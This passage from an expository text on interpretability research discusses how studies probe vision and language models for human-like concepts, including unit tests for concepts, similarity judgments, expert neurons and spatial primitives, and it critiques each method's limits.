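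Models that generate text can use more than a single summary vector. The position-based mechanism in Qwen2-VL, for example, lets the model look up an object's features in the relevant patches. Qwen2-VL still makes more errors when objects share features, so newer models may have reduced the problem without solving it. Early failures in CLIP are therefore poor evidence about what vision models in general can represent.

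### Unit tests for concepts

Behavioural tests are more informative when researchers combine them with probes and interventions. Lovering and Pavlick did this in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), which turned part of Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts into four pass-or-fail tests. Each of their artificial pictures had one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge, which gave 18 classes with invented names. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. The researchers tested three pretrained networks, two of them from CLIP, and two networks trained only on these pictures.

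1. **Grounding:** does the system name a picture by the properties that define its class? The networks were about 98% accurate. When 99% of each class had the same colour in training and the test pictures broke this pattern, the pretrained networks still reached about 75%, where guessing would give 5.6%.
2. **Reuse:** does a probe for "vertical" trained on some classes work on others? It was right about 75% of the time on new classes if it had seen only one class for each layout, and more often if it had seen many.
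3. **Modularity:** does removing the layout leave the shape and edge intact? Erasing one linear direction largely succeeded, although the other properties sometimes suffered when the probes had seen few classes.
4. **Causation:** does removing the layout stop the system from telling apart classes that differ only in layout? All five networks failed, because they could still distinguish these classes far too well.

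Together, the results for modularity and causation suggest that the classifier for the 18 names did not rely on the same directions as the probes for layout. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks might represent "dax" as a separate symbol as well as representing its parts. The erasing method may also explain the results, because the researchers removed only the most important direction for each property and the classifier could have used others. Removing more directions lowered performance for all the properties, so they could not isolate the one they wanted.

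The failure is also weaker evidence against the pretrained networks than it seems. These networks had never learned the invented names, so Lovering and Pavlick trained a linear classifier on their activations to produce them. The test therefore compared two classifiers the researchers had trained, and did not compare a property with how the network itself uses it. The classes were also simple conjunctions, in which order doesn't matter, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a network can represent who did what to whom.

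### Shapes with rearranged parts

Some tests use pictures designed to affect people in a particular way. Theories of recognition by parts, such as geon theory, imply that people will notice when the relations between parts change, even if the parts stay the same. These changes should also affect a network that recognises objects by the same kind of structure.

Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested this in 2022 with animal silhouettes. They rearranged each silhouette to disrupt its overall configuration while preserving its local features. This made the animals harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the deep networks they tested. Making the networks' training or architecture more like the brain did not remove the difference.

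In 2023, Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues compared changes to the relations between an object's parts with other changes to its shape. The number of changed relations best predicted people's responses, while convolutional networks were equally sensitive to all the changes. Training networks on objects that could be told apart only by these relations did not make them more sensitive to relations in general.

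These are good reasons to doubt that the tested networks recognise objects as people do. They don't show that the arrangement of parts is missing from the activations, because a network might represent it without using it to name an animal. A probe for relations between parts, followed by an intervention, could show which explanation is right. The tested networks were also trained mainly to classify objects, and models trained on other tasks may respond differently.

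### Similarity judgments by people and models

Comparisons of concepts usually rely on similarity. In an odd-one-out task, people see three objects, such as a dog, a cat and a hammer, and choose the one that fits least well. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected about 1.5 million such choices for 1,854 objects and published the results in 2020. They gave each object a list of non-negative numbers x, and adjusted the lists to predict the choices. For objects i, j and k, the probability that people choose k as the odd one out is

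P(k) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / (exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ))

The model needed only 49 dimensions, and most were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" or "made of metal". In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues applied the same approach to 4.7 million choices made by a language model and a multimodal model. They obtained 66 dimensions, many of which were also interpretable and resembled those from people.

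The match is evidence that people and models group objects in similar ways, but the dimensions are not necessarily primitives of either. The formula depends only on dot products, which stay the same when all the lists are rotated together, so many different sets of axes predict the choices equally well. The axes look meaningful partly because the method requires non-negative numbers and favours lists with few large entries. The dimensions describe the model's choices, so researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether its activations have corresponding parts.

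In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) compared people's judgments with neurons inside language models. For each concept, they took 400 sentences about it and 1,000 sentences about other things, and tested how well each neuron could separate the two sets. Neurons scoring above a threshold counted as experts for the concept. The similarity of two concepts was the number of experts they shared, divided by the number of neurons that were experts for at least one of them. If "cat" and "dog" each had 300 experts and shared 200, their similarity would be 200/400, or 0.5.

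On 1,000 word pairs, these values correlated with people's ratings at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on model size. The agreement between people was 0.84. Similarities between single-word embeddings from the models' last layer reached only 0.25. The experts also reflected categories. Of the expert neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts for "animal". Across ten categories, this share ranged from 32% to 76%, compared with less than 15% in the baselines.

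The comparison with embeddings is somewhat unfair, since the neurons' scores come from hundreds of sentences and each embedding comes from a single word. Sentences about cats often mention dogs or pets too, so a neuron that responds to words about pets could be an expert for both cats and dogs without representing either animal. The result shows that related concepts activate overlapping sets of neurons. Like other similarity measures, this overlap may also give more weight to features that are prominent in the activations than to those that matter most to the model's answers.

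### Spatial primitives in language models

Researchers can also start from a theory of human abilities and test each proposed part. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, divided spatial reasoning into three primitives, based on research into cognitive maps, mental rotation and navigation. They wrote multiple-choice questions for each in English, Chinese and Arabic, and had models answer without reasoning in words first. They also trained linear probes to predict the relevant spatial variable from the activations. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in English. A probe that always predicted the average would get an R² of 0.

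| Proposed primitive | What the model has to work out | Accuracy | Best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining relations | Where A is relative to C, given A and B, and B and C | 49% | 0.37 |
| Transforming a viewpoint | Which way someone faces after several turns | 28% | −0.01 |
| Updating a position | The coordinates after a series of movements | 62% | 0.40 |

In one passage, the paper gives a lower R² of about 0.25 for the last task, so the exact value is uncertain. For direction, accuracy was near chance, and no probe could predict the direction at any layer, in any of the three languages or three models. The models tended to choose common answers such as north and east.

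Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered at most 4% of the questions correctly, which is much worse than guessing and suggests that it did not answer in the required format. Yet the probes for relations and positions worked about as well on this model as on Qwen, so accuracy alone would have been misleading.

An and colleagues also found that patching activations in layers 14–18 moved the answers about position towards the position in the patched text, while patching the final layers had little effect. Disabling the features most closely connected with position lowered accuracy by 14.5%. Disabling features for direction lowered accuracy on the direction task by 29%, although the probes had found no direction to decode. No model scored above 28% on this task, so the 29% must be relative to an accuracy already close to chance. The disabled features might have responded to words such as "north" rather than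 to the direction the model needed to calculate.

The important features for the three tasks overlapped by only 12–18%, which An and colleagues take as evidence against a single spatial representation that serves all three. This is plausible but not certain, because they trained separate autoencoders at the layers where each task's probe worked best, and these can divide the same information into different features. The models were also small by current standards. Larger models, or models that reason before they answer, may keep track of direction.

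### Does a human theory find only human-like parts?

One could object that a search guided by human theories can find only human-like parts. If researchers test only for objects, roles and relations, they will never discover a part that psychologists haven't thought of. A network might use parts that have no human name, such as a direction that mixes colour, texture and typical background. Probes for colour and texture could still succeed, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that colour and texture are the network's parts.

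The main reply to the objection that this method can find only what researchers expect is that explicit hypotheses can fail, and some have failed. The language models in An and colleagues' study showed no sign of representing direction, although direction is an important part of theories of human navigation. Lovering and Pavlick's networks failed the test of causation. In the tensor product studies, codes based on grammatical roles fitted the sentence vectors of language models worse than codes based on word positions.

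This reply answers the objection that the approach cannot be falsified, but it does not address what the approach misses. When a hypothesis fails, either the proposed part is absent or the test did not detect it, and the failure does not show what the network has instead. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge this limitation. They assumed that Fodor's theory was correct for their artificial pictures and tested whether networks fit it. They think researchers do not yet have the data and theories to settle whether networks are like people.

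Single-attribute probing has the same weakness, since people choose the attributes. Sometimes choosing a better human concept solves the problem, as "mine" and "yours" did for OthelloGPT. Sparse autoencoders depend less on such guesses, but people interpreting the features may recognise only those that match concepts they already have.

Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing a human theory with simpler strategies that would produce the same behaviour. Psychologists who study animals have done this with relational match-to-sample, the pair-matching task described earlier. Mike Young and colleagues showed that certain animals that appeared to understand the relation were responding to entropy, a measure of variety. Two identical items have an entropy of 0 bits and two different items have 1 bit, so an animal can choose the right pair by matching entropy, without comparing relations. The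 two explanations predict different activations in a network. A code for variety should change gradually as a larger set of items becomes more mixed, while a code for "all the same" should change mainly when the first different item appears.
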